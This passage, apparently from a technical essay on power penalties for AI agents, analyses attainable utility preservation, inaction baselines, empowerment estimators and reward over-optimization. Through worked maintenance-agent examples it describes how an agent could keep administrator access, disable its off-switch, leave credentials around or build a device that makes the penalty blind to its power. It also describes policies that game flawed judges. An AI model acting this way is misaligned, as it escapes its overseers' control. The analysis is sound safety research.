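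The amount of evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires four times as much data. Guaranteeing accuracy everywhere takes a lot of data. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, about 390,000 samples per state-action pair, or 25 million in all, are enough to be 95% sure that a model with 16 states and four actions has an L1 error of at most 0.01 everywhere. Fewer samples might also be enough. Nayebi's bound on failure also requires accuracy everywhere.

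### Estimates of empowerment

Empowerment estimates have a different bias. Researchers often train a network to find a lower bound on the mutual information between actions and outcomes, and use that bound as the estimate. A lower bound is a poor choice for a power penalty because its error makes the agent look less powerful than it is.

The error can be large, and more training doesn't remove it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns *N* samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the underlying distribution. They prove that, with a probability of at least 96%, such a method returns no more than

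$$2\ln N+5$$

For a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats (about 47 bits), no matter how large the true value is.

Samples can't rule out rare events, such as a login that works once in a thousand attempts. Given a distribution with very high mutual information, we can therefore construct another with much less that usually produces samples that look the same. A method guaranteed not to overstate the second distribution's mutual information must also give a low estimate for the first.

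Forty-seven bits is enough for a grid, but a language-model agent can exceed it in one sentence. Choosing freely among 1,024 words gives 10 bits per word, so an agent that can write ten such words to a file has 100 bits of influence over the file's contents. By McAllester and Stratos's formula, certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the required sample size as exponential in the mutual information. If an agent's empowerment rose from 60 to 100 bits, an estimator with a million samples and this guarantee would report at most 47 bits both times, so a penalty on the difference could be zero.

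The theorem covers only methods with a guarantee for all distributions. McAllester and Stratos say that estimators without such a guarantee may still be useful, and they propose one that subtracts one estimated entropy from another. It did better than the lower bounds in their synthetic tests, but it can overestimate or underestimate, so a designer wouldn't know whether the penalty was too large or too small.

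Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) face the same trade-off in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their method, EELMA, estimates empowerment from logs of an agent's text observations and actions. It trains two networks to recognise which future observation belongs to a given moment. One receives the current observation and the action, and the other receives only the observation. If the network that receives the action is much better at recognising the future observation, the action had a lot of influence.

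If the true future is among the candidates, each network's training objective is a lower bound that can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates. EELMA avoids this ceiling by subtracting one network's raw scores from the other's, but the difference is no longer a lower bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bias can remain when the number of candidates is finite or training is imperfect.

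EELMA was tested in text versions of a 5-by-5 grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. This is good evidence that EELMA can rank states by how much influence they give an agent, at least in small games. A penalty also depends on the size of the differences between states, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. Counting how often each outcome follows each action did much worse when the same state was described in different words, such as "agent is located at x=2,y=1" and "agent stands at x,y=2,1".

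The bigger problem for a power penalty is that EELMA leaves out the maximum in Salge and colleagues' definition. Song and colleagues instead use the agent's actual behaviour, and call the result effective empowerment. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, its action there adds no information, so its effective empowerment in that state is zero. An agent that seizes a server at every chance would score zero at that moment, as would an agent that never does. Effective empowerment may be a reasonable measure of how varied an agent's influence has been, but power also includes what the agent could do and hasn't done.

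## Predicting what would have happened without the action

Every AUP penalty depends on the value of waiting, which is a forecast of events that usually don't happen. When the maintenance agent values waiting at 10, it is predicting what would happen to the faulty server, the network and its own access if it did nothing.

### Three versions of doing nothing

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines for penalties of this kind.

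The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began work. It requires only a record, not a forecast, but it penalizes the agent for changes the agent didn't cause. In one test grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Agents that compared their abilities with those they had in the starting state took the dish off the belt before anyone could eat it. A similar baseline uses the agent's present state instead. Turner pointed out a worse fault in that baseline in a comment on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020). An agent that is running now and could avoid shutdown would receive a large penalty for letting people switch it off.

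The never-acted baseline, which most papers call the inaction baseline, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline keeps penalizing the agent for its successes. If the maintenance agent repairs the server, its attainable utility is 10.5 against a baseline of 10, and it receives a penalty of 0.05 at every step for as long as the server works. After 20 steps the penalties add up to the whole reward of 1.0, and the agent would have done better to break the server again once it had collected the reward. Krakovna and colleagues saw an agent undo its own work in this way in a grid where it earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt. It took the vase off and then put it back, and the vase broke.

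AUP uses the stepwise-inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. AUP penalizes the agent once for each action, when it acts, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work.

| Baseline | What the model has to predict | Steps ahead | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing | 0 | Agent resists ordinary change |
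| Never acted | The course of the world without the agent | Every step since the start | Agent undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The result of one wait | 1 | Misses delayed effects |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | "Act, then wait" and "wait" | As many as the designer chooses, twice | Assumes the agent stops acting |

On top of this, each baseline needs value estimates for the states it compares.

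Turner and colleagues varied only the baseline in their 2019 agent. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person and disabled its own off-switch. With a baseline in which it had never acted, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, it passed all five tests. All of these agents planned with a perfect model, so the failures came from the baselines, not from bad forecasts. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model in 2018 and left learning the baseline to future work.

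### Act, then wait

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, one step later the vase is still whole. By the time it hits the ground, a broken vase is what would happen anyway, and the stepwise baseline charges nothing for it. The remedy is an inaction rollout, the kind of simulation that exposed the off-switch. It compares two versions of the next *k* steps:

$$\big|\hat V_i(\text{act, then wait } k-1 \text{ steps})-\hat V_i(\text{wait } k \text{ steps})\big|$$

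Turner and colleagues made this comparison only at step 9, so an effect that appeared at step 12 would not have been penalized. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, giving the state *k* steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. This counts later effects too, but with γ = 0.99 about 90% of the weight falls on states ten or more steps ahead, so the penalty depends mostly on the predictions that the model is worst at.

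Waiting too long can also leave a temporary gain in ability unpenalized, because the gain may have faded by the end of the wait. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the forum post that introduced AUP, therefore uses the larger of an immediate penalty and a long-term one.

These rollouts don't need a complete world model. As Vika explains, the model only has to predict the outcome of doing nothing in each state. But those states include ones that the agent can reach only by taking the action in question.

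### Why these forecasts are weak

A competent agent rarely waits. Even in the 2019 grids, where the agent began by choosing at random among five actions, the chance of nine waits in a row from a given step was about one in two million. The 4,000 random episodes, of at most 20 steps each, contained at most 48,000 stretches of nine steps, so the agent probably never saw nine waits in a row. This hardly matters in a grid, because the state contains everything relevant and a model can predict a long wait one step at a time. In a company, the agent can't see how many complaints have reached an engineer, and what happens on the ninth wait may depend on that number.

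*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) did make agents learn the baseline. It gave them a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, excluding tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The agents estimated the default course of events from their own experience of waiting. In states where an agent had never waited, it assumed that waiting changed nothing. The learned baseline worked about as well as an exact model. In the sushi grid, agents that approximated the bonus with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. But the effects of waiting are easy to learn in the sushi grid, since the belt moves one square whatever the agent does and the customer never reacts to the agent.

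The maintenance agent would badly underestimate the penalty for renewing its access if it assumed that waiting changes nothing. Suppose it has repaired the server and its temporary access will lapse at the next step unless the agent renews it. Waiting is worth 10.5 and renewing is worth 16, so the penalty for renewing should be 5.5 / 10.5, or 0.52. If the agent has never waited while holding access, it assumes that the access would stay open. Waiting then also appears to be worth 16, so the agent calculates a penalty of 0 for renewing.

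Errors also compound along a rollout. If the model misplaces 0.1% of the probability each time it simulates a wait, up to 0.9% can be in the wrong place after 9 waits, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. With γ = 0.996, values run up to 250, so nine waits can put the value of each version off by 2.2 and the difference between them off by 4.5. The rollout is worth that error for the off-switch, where it reveals a difference of about 250, but not for a harmless action whose true effect is zero, which could now get a penalty of 4.5 before scaling.

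Prediction errors compound most with the never-acted baseline, because its rollout grows with the time the agent has been running. An agent that takes one step a minute passes 1,000 steps in 17 hours.

The agent also has to predict what people would do, which depends on the default it uses. Lindner and colleagues distinguish a world in which nobody deployed the agent from one in which it is present but idle, because its mere presence can affect what happens around it. A company without a maintenance agent would have an engineer on call, but if the agent is present and idle, everyone may assume it is dealing with the fault, and the server could stay down all night.

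*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives an example in which a wrong prediction about a person changes the penalty. To switch the agent off, a person must spend one turn taking out the off-switch and another pressing it. The agent initially considers this unlikely, so the penalty for disabling the switch would be light. Once it sees the person take out the switch, it is nearly certain of being shut down, and the penalty becomes prohibitive. The example ends well because the agent has already achieved its goal and never had a reason to disable the switch early.

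An agent with more to gain might not wait for the warning. Let *p* be its probability that people will shut it down, let staying on be worth *V* and shutdown worth 0, and use the value of waiting as the scale. Disabling the switch then has a penalty of

$$\frac{V-(1-p)V}{(1-p)V}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

times λ. At *p* = 0.5 this is 1, and at *p* = 0.05 it is 0.053. An agent that underestimates how willing people are to switch it off can therefore remove the switch cheaply on a quiet day.

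### Access that would have come anyway

The maintenance agent's most damaging mistake is to expect that it would gain power even if it did nothing. Suppose its model wrongly predicts that an engineer will probably give it permanent access to fix the server if the server stays broken. Its estimate for waiting rises from 10 to 15. The other two values are correct, and λ is 1.

| Action | Attainable utility | Penalty | Score | Score with the correct baseline |
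|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair and return access | 10.5 | 4.5 / 15 = 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Repair and keep access | 16 | 1 / 15 = 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.80 |

The penalty for the harmless repair is now more than four times the penalty for the power gain. AUP penalizes losses as well as gains, so it penalizes the agent for "losing" access that it never had and was never going to get.

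A designer who noticed the bad behaviour might raise λ, which would make it worse. Keeping the access has a higher task reward and a lower penalty than returning it, so the agent prefers keeping it to returning it at every λ. When λ is above 21, the agent stops repairing servers altogether.

A smaller mistake would also change the agent's choice. If permanent access is worth 16, an estimate of 15 corresponds to a probability of about 83% that access would come anyway. An overestimate of just over 1 is enough to change the choice, and that corresponds to a probability of only 17%.

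A baseline that is too low has a milder result. If the agent expects the whole network to decay while it waits, and estimates the value of waiting at 5, the two repairs score −0.10 and −0.80, and the agent does nothing. That doesn't help the company, but it doesn't give the agent any power either.

If the engineer really would hand over the access, the scores are the same as when the prediction is wrong, and on the usual account of baselines they are correct. Krakovna and colleagues say that a baseline should filter out outcomes that the agent didn't cause. That makes sense for broken vases, but a designer who worries about an agent's power may care less about who caused it. In a company that hands out permissions freely, a power penalty with an accurate stepwise baseline will hardly restrain the agent.

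### The agent will not in fact wait

Rollouts also assume that the agent will take this one action and then stop, which the agent knows is false. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that may jump but can't plan its landing. In one grid in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent has to cross a dog's path. It waits until near the end of its plan because the simulation would otherwise leave it standing in the dog's way.

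Besides exposing the off-switch, the premise is useful when people shut the agent down halfway through a plan, because the agent has already been penalized for what follows if it stops there.

But the rollout penalizes the agent for damage it intends to prevent, and then gives it no reason to prevent that damage. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving the door open. Vika gives a version in which a car has accelerated towards a red light and a pedestrian. Running the light is now the default, so the agent would probably be penalized for braking.

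The same thing happens with temporary access if the maintenance agent's job is split into two steps and the access stays open until the agent closes it. The penalty for taking the access is 0.60, because the rollout leaves it open. Handing it back after the repair adds a penalty of 0.34, as handing back the second network did. Returning the access leaves the agent with 1.0 − 0.94 = 0.06, and keeping it leaves 1.4 − 0.60 = 0.80, so the agent keeps it. With the same values, the agent made the opposite choice when it decided everything in one step.

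Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action, rather than simulating inaction. This requires a complete world model, because the simulated agent now acts. It also makes the penalty depend on a plan that the agent may abandon. If the policy is to return the access, the penalty for taking it is only 0.05. But one step later, the penalty is still 0.34 for returning it and zero for keeping it, so the agent has an incentive to keep it and finish with 1.35. Stuart Armstrong interpreted the red-light example as showing that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time.

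The never-acted baseline handles temporary access better. The penalty is 0.60 for each step with the access open and 0.05 for each step after its return, so the agent gives the access back. Vika prefers this baseline for that reason, and proposes to stop the agent from undoing its work by rewarding it for every step that the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, since it keeps receiving rewards after the work is over. Vika's alternative is to restart the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. This also shortens the forecast, because the model only has to predict what would have happened without the agent since its last success.

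### When waiting does harm

Comparing an action with doing nothing assumes that doing nothing is a reasonable baseline. For an agent driving a car, doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill in the crash.

This narrows the useful range of λ for a power penalty. Suppose the maintenance agent runs a cooling system. Its attainable utility is 1 if it stops, 10 if it keeps the system running, and 16 if it also holds on to administrator access. The task rewards are 0, 1.0 and 1.4, as before. The penalties for the last two options are then 9λ and 15λ. The agent keeps the access if λ is below 0.067 and lets the cooling fail if λ is above 0.111. In the original example, any λ from 0.73 to 20 worked.

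The obvious fix is to choose a better default than inaction. Lindner and colleagues mention safe policies written by experts, though these take time and aren't always feasible. Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens, so that AUP penalizes the agent for departing from it. Overman and Bayati compare against a "distinguished baseline action", which doesn't have to be inaction. A simple default policy would also ease the shortage of data. A company that ran a basic maintenance script before it bought the agent has logs of what happens under the script, but probably none of what happens when nobody does anything.

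### Effects that nobody can predict

Almost any action changes the distant future. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which can alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and lead to a different person being born. If the agent compares one exact future with another, every action has an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues note that better prediction makes this worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can work out all the differences. A large λ then stops the agent from acting at all, while a small λ lets it act under a penalty that doesn't separate real damage from changes in the weather.

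Naiff and Goel conclude that an impact measure should count only predictable effects. But an agent can choose how predictable its effects are.

A rule might count an effect only if the agent gives it a probability of at least 90%. After the repair, the maintenance agent could leave its access credentials in a shared folder, where it thinks there is an 80% chance that some automatic process will keep them active. The expected task reward is 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.32. The rule excludes the effect of keeping the credentials because 80% is below the threshold, so the penalty is 0.05 and the score is 1.27, well above the 0.95 for returning the access properly. Without the rule, the expected attainable utility would be 14.9, the penalty 0.49 and the score 0.83.

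The rule also rewards the agent for not learning how the automatic process works. If the agent read the code and learned that the process always keeps credentials alive, the penalty for the same act would rise to 0.60. Lindner and colleagues reject limiting the agent's ability to predict as a solution, because an agent that can't foresee the consequences of its actions can't avoid the bad ones.

Lindner and colleagues prefer Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single futures. The agent estimates how likely each state is if it acts and how likely it is under the baseline, averaging over everything it doesn't control. The penalty measures the distance between these two distributions. If a storm is equally likely to cut the network either way, it doesn't add to the penalty, even though its exact date would differ. In 2021, they knew of no penalty that worked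 this way.

Measuring the distance between distributions would also deal with some deliberate unpredictability. Suppose that waiting leaves attainable utility at exactly 10, while running an untested program leaves it at 4 or 16 with equal probability. Both options average 10, so AUP's difference in expected values is zero, but the distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is at its maximum. This only helps if the agent's model contains the right possibilities. An effect to which the model gives no probability, like the second network before the agent found it, is missing from both distributions.

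## When the agent searches for actions that its penalty underrates

So far, the maintenance agent has had only one way to keep its access, but a capable agent could find many. It could leave a session open, create a second account, copy its credentials, or schedule a nightly task to renew its access. The estimator gives each method a value with its own error, and the agent chooses the method with the best score.

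Suppose every version is really worth 16 for the network goal. The estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and the values of waiting and of returning the access are exact. Keeping the access beats returning it if its estimate falls below 14.5, which happens for any single version with a probability of about 7%. With *n* versions, the probability that at least one estimate falls below 14.5 is

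$$1-(1-0.067)^n$$

| Versions | Chance that the agent keeps access | Average lowest estimate | Average score of that version | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 16.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 50% | 14.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 97% | 13.8 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 12.8 | 1.12 | 0.80 |

The estimator is equally accurate in every row. The bias arises because the agent picks the version with the best score, which is usually one whose power the estimator has underestimated.

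Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. With a power penalty, the company is the one surprised, because its agent has more power than the penalty accounted for.

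The numbers in the table assume that the errors are independent and that λ is 1, and a designer can influence both. A single network that produces all the estimates will probably make similar errors on similar versions. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the agent keeps access with fifty versions falls from 97% to about 54%, and if the errors are identical, it falls to 7%. With λ = 2, an estimate has to fall below 12.5 before the agent chooses to keep the access. The chance with fifty versions is then about 1%, and the agent needs about 3,000 versions to reach 50%. But a larger λ also increases the penalty that noise adds to harmless actions, so the agent may stop working.

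### Goodhart's law and the tails of the error

The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), of which two matter most here. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the true quantity plus noise, so selecting on the measure also selects for the noise. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the agent into unusual situations where the measure and the quantity are no longer correlated.

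The regressional case has a simple formula. Suppose the true quantity has an average of μ, and the measure equals the true quantity plus independent noise that averages zero. If both are normally distributed and the measure comes out at *x*, then, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, the true quantity is on average

$$\mu+w\,(x-\mu),\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

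The weight *w* is the true quantity's share of the total variance.

Suppose the versions of keeping access differ in power, with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. A version with an estimate of 14 then has a true value of 15 on average, because half of the apparent difference is noise. A designer who knew both variances could correct every estimate this way before using it in the penalty. In the earlier example, where every version is worth exactly 16, the corrected estimate would always be 16 and the agent would return the access. *Embedded Agency* says this form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. It adds that the calculation is often infeasible.

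If regressional Goodhart were the only problem, searching harder would never make the true quantity worse. In the formula, when the measured value improves, the true value also improves on average, but by less. If the true value falls as the measured value improves, either the noise isn't as simple as the formula assumes or another mechanism is involved.

The tails of the error distribution make a big difference. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak version of Goodhart's law, while with power-law errors the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the usual assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This doesn't change the nature of the effect if the goal and the error both have light tails, but they give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which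 over-optimization does occur.

Errors in power estimates can easily have heavy tails, because a missing ability produces a large error in a few places and none elsewhere. Suppose that one in a thousand versions of keeping access goes through the second network, which the world model leaves out. The estimate for that version is 11 instead of 16, and every other estimate is exact. The errors have an average of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which would look excellent in a test. If they were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the agent would practically never keep the access. But an agent that compares 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one of the bad estimates, and one that compares 5,000 has a 99% chance. The version it finds scores 1.30, and λ would have to be above 8 to stop the agent from choosing it.

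### Planners that exploit a learned world model

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this kind of failure in planners, which search a learned world model for the actions with the best predicted outcome. They used several published world models. In one task, Wall, an agent has to navigate between two rooms joined by a door. The planner samples 300 action sequences, predicts where each one leads, shifts its sampling towards the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, and repeats this 30 times.

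Tian and colleagues executed the plan in a simulator after every round of the search. Across 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the plan's predicted final distance from the goal kept falling. Within 30 rounds, the planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its plan after round 30 failed on 64 of them. In every case where Tian and colleagues could compare the two, the model gave the failing plan a better score than the one that had worked.

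Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Some of the bad plans used actions outside the range of the training data, which fits extremal Goodhart. Keeping actions within that range cut the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%, but it made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In that task, each action was ordinary, and the model mispredicted the effect of combining them.

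On Wall, the model's predicted cost was almost useless for telling good plans from bad ones, scoring 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small additional network that inferred the total movement between two consecutive states did help. Tian and colleagues penalized plans whose actions didn't match the movement inferred from their predicted states, and the final success rate on Wall rose from 39% to 76%. They traced the bad plans on Wall to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. Retraining the model on corrected labels brought the success rate to 82%.

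The estimator could also use a planner like this, since attainable utility is the value of the best plan. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to reach the second room, the door is locked, and the agent could take the key. Taking the key should have a large penalty because it makes the goal attainable. But if a long search finds a plan that the model wrongly predicts will pass through the wall, the goal already seems attainable without the key. Waiting and taking the key then have about the same estimated value, so the penalty for taking the key is close to zero. The estimator's search favours overestimates of attainable utility and the agent's search favours underestimates of the penalty, so here the two errors combine to hide a gain in power.

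*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a learned model can be exploitable however small its errors are. A model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their real-world values, as in Zhu and colleagues' two-step task. If the agent can choose any policy that depends only on the current state (a stationary policy), every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all as equal. The same holds if the agent can choose only among nearly optimal policies, or only among nearly deterministic ones.

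The paper then asks when the wrong rankings are at least small. With rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any step. No two policies can be ranked wrongly by more than ε in both the model and the real world if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

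For a model that misplaces 0.5% of the probability at each step and a tolerance of 1, the limit on the effective horizon is about 15 steps, or a γ of about 0.93. The first AUP experiments had an effective horizon of 250 steps, where the same tolerance requires a model that misplaces no more than 0.0016% of the probability at each step. These are worst-case guarantees and don't measure how likely a search is to find a badly ranked policy.

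Some planners show little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner that adjusts its actions by following gradients through the model, and found only small differences in thirty test episodes on one task, swinging up a jointed pendulum. It suggests this is because the planner looks only a few steps ahead and replans at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its returns by about 2, with no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. However, the overestimate grew with the planning horizon, from 2.05–2.19 at 10 steps to 2.41–2.56 at 30.

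Both results suggest keeping plans short, although a power penalty with a short horizon misses the slower abilities.

Another remedy is to retrain the world model on the planner's failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a fixed world model learned to rely on grasps that missed a cube, because the model predicted that the cube would stick to the robot arm anyway. The researchers ran the planner, recorded its failures, retrained the model on them and then retrained the planner. On the harder problems, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and, after two rounds, from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. A missed grasp does little harm, but the equivalent failure for a power penalty is an agent gaining more power than its estimator predicted. The designer would have to let this happen to collect the data. The agent's own actions would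 also determine what data the estimator trains on, which raises separate problems.

### Policies that over-optimize a learned judge

Language models trained against a learned judge show similar results. The judge's score is the proxy, and researchers compare it with a better measure of quality, usually called the gold score. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established the basic pattern, in which the gold score first rises with optimization and then falls.

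In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weak judge, and every 20 steps they had both that judge and a stronger one grade its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weak judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by almost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

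The stronger judge is also imperfect, but Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, and couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. They reduced the problem by randomly removing 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. This barely changed the peak, but the final score on science questions was about 53% instead of 46%. A designer could similarly try drawing a new random subset of auxiliary goals at each training step.

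The quality of the judge matters too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical questions with a weak judge and a strong one, then tested the policies on an independent benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

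These experiments all use a stronger model as a substitute for the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where the truth can be computed exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action, and a program checks which facts determined the decision in any of 124,416 possible situations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed versions of this check.

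One flawed check tested only whether the facts cited in an explanation were sufficient for the decision, so adding irrelevant facts didn't affect the score. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one example citing eight facts when three determined the decision. The flawed check's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact check raised the true score to 0.87. Random errors in reading the explanation slowed learning but didn't produce padding, and flaws that preserved the ranking of explanations did no harm.

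Arunkumar and colleagues call a check optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. In their main experiments, optimistic checks did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same rate of wrong comparisons. Optimistic checks also did more damage in further runs with other models and software, but the size of the difference didn't hold up, and five planned attempts to explain the size of the damage failed. For a power penalty, underestimating power is the optimistic error, because it raises the agent's score. So the direction of an error probably matters as well as its size, which is a reason to overestimate power when the estimate is uncertain.

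How much search can a learned measure support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, had it compare up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller models on the results. Each smaller model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is

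$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards, *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question, and *K* measures how far optimization has moved the policy from where it started. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a *K* of about 8. Once *K* passes the logarithm, more search can't produce a larger gain, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Raising the useful limit on *K* by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

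The measured peak rewards fit this formula well, though for the smallest model a formula without the square root fit almost as well. Aouad and colleagues didn't study power, but if power estimates behave similarly, a designer should let the agent compare fewer plans when the estimator has less data.

It isn't clear whether larger models make the problem worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews evidence that more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards more, but also cites a study in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe because the agent is extraordinarily competent, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They also show that limiting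 the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

None of these experiments involved a power penalty. Together they show that searching against a learned measure often finds its errors, but that the damage depends on the task, the length of the search and the direction of the errors.

### A device that keeps the measure flat

A search can also find plans that make the agent more powerful even when its estimates are accurate. In 2020, Turner described such a plan for an agent with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. The agent builds a machine that watches its behaviour. If the agent starts to pursue the auxiliary goal, the machine limits it to the survival prospects it had at the start. The agent can then gain as much power as it likes for other purposes without changing its attainable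 utility for the auxiliary goal.

The maintenance agent could do this with a short program. The agent keeps its administrator access and installs a monitor that revokes the access only if the agent tries to take control of the network. The true attainable utility for the network goal is then 10.5, the same as after an honest repair, because an agent that pursued this goal would lose its access.

| Action | Task reward | True attainable utility | Penalty | Score |
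|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and return access | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Repair and keep access | 1.4 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Repair, keep access and install the monitor | 1.4 | 10.5 | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The agent prefers the monitor to returning the access at every λ. A perfect estimator gives the same numbers, so more data, less noise or a more cautious estimate wouldn't change them. The agent still has a lot of power, since it could use the access to read private messages or copy itself, for example, but it has arranged for the single auxiliary goal to no longer reflect that power.

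More auxiliary goals make such a device harder to build, because it has to recognise an attempt at each goal and respond by the right amount. But the agent only has to reduce the penalty enough for the plan to score better than the alternatives.

A commenter on TurnTrout's 2018 post introducing AUP had already proposed a similar device, for an agent that has found a way to seize control in 100 steps. The device watches the agent and can delay it by one step, so that acting and doing nothing have the same measured impact. One step is enough because, if the opportunity to seize control stays open, the agent is penalized only for having its power one step early.

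### Making the task the measured goal

Turner's answer to the monitor was to use the agent's own task reward *R* as the auxiliary goal. An agent usually wants power so that it can do better at its own goal. It can't become better able to achieve *R* without becoming better able to achieve *R*, so there is no gap between the two for a device to exploit. The agent actually maximizes the reward with the penalty subtracted, which is a different goal, but since the penalty is never negative,

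$$V_R(s)\ \ge\ V_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)$$

in every state. Limiting the attainable utility for *R* therefore also limits how well the agent can do at what it is maximizing.

Turner made three further changes. The original penalty would charge the agent for the reward it earns immediately, so he compared only the attainable utilities after the action. He divided by the amount the agent loses by waiting, the rescaling that already appeared in the discussion of proxies. And he dropped the penalty for losses of ability, since an agent that holds back from its best plan will often lose some. The result is

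$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\!\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid\varnothing],\,0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

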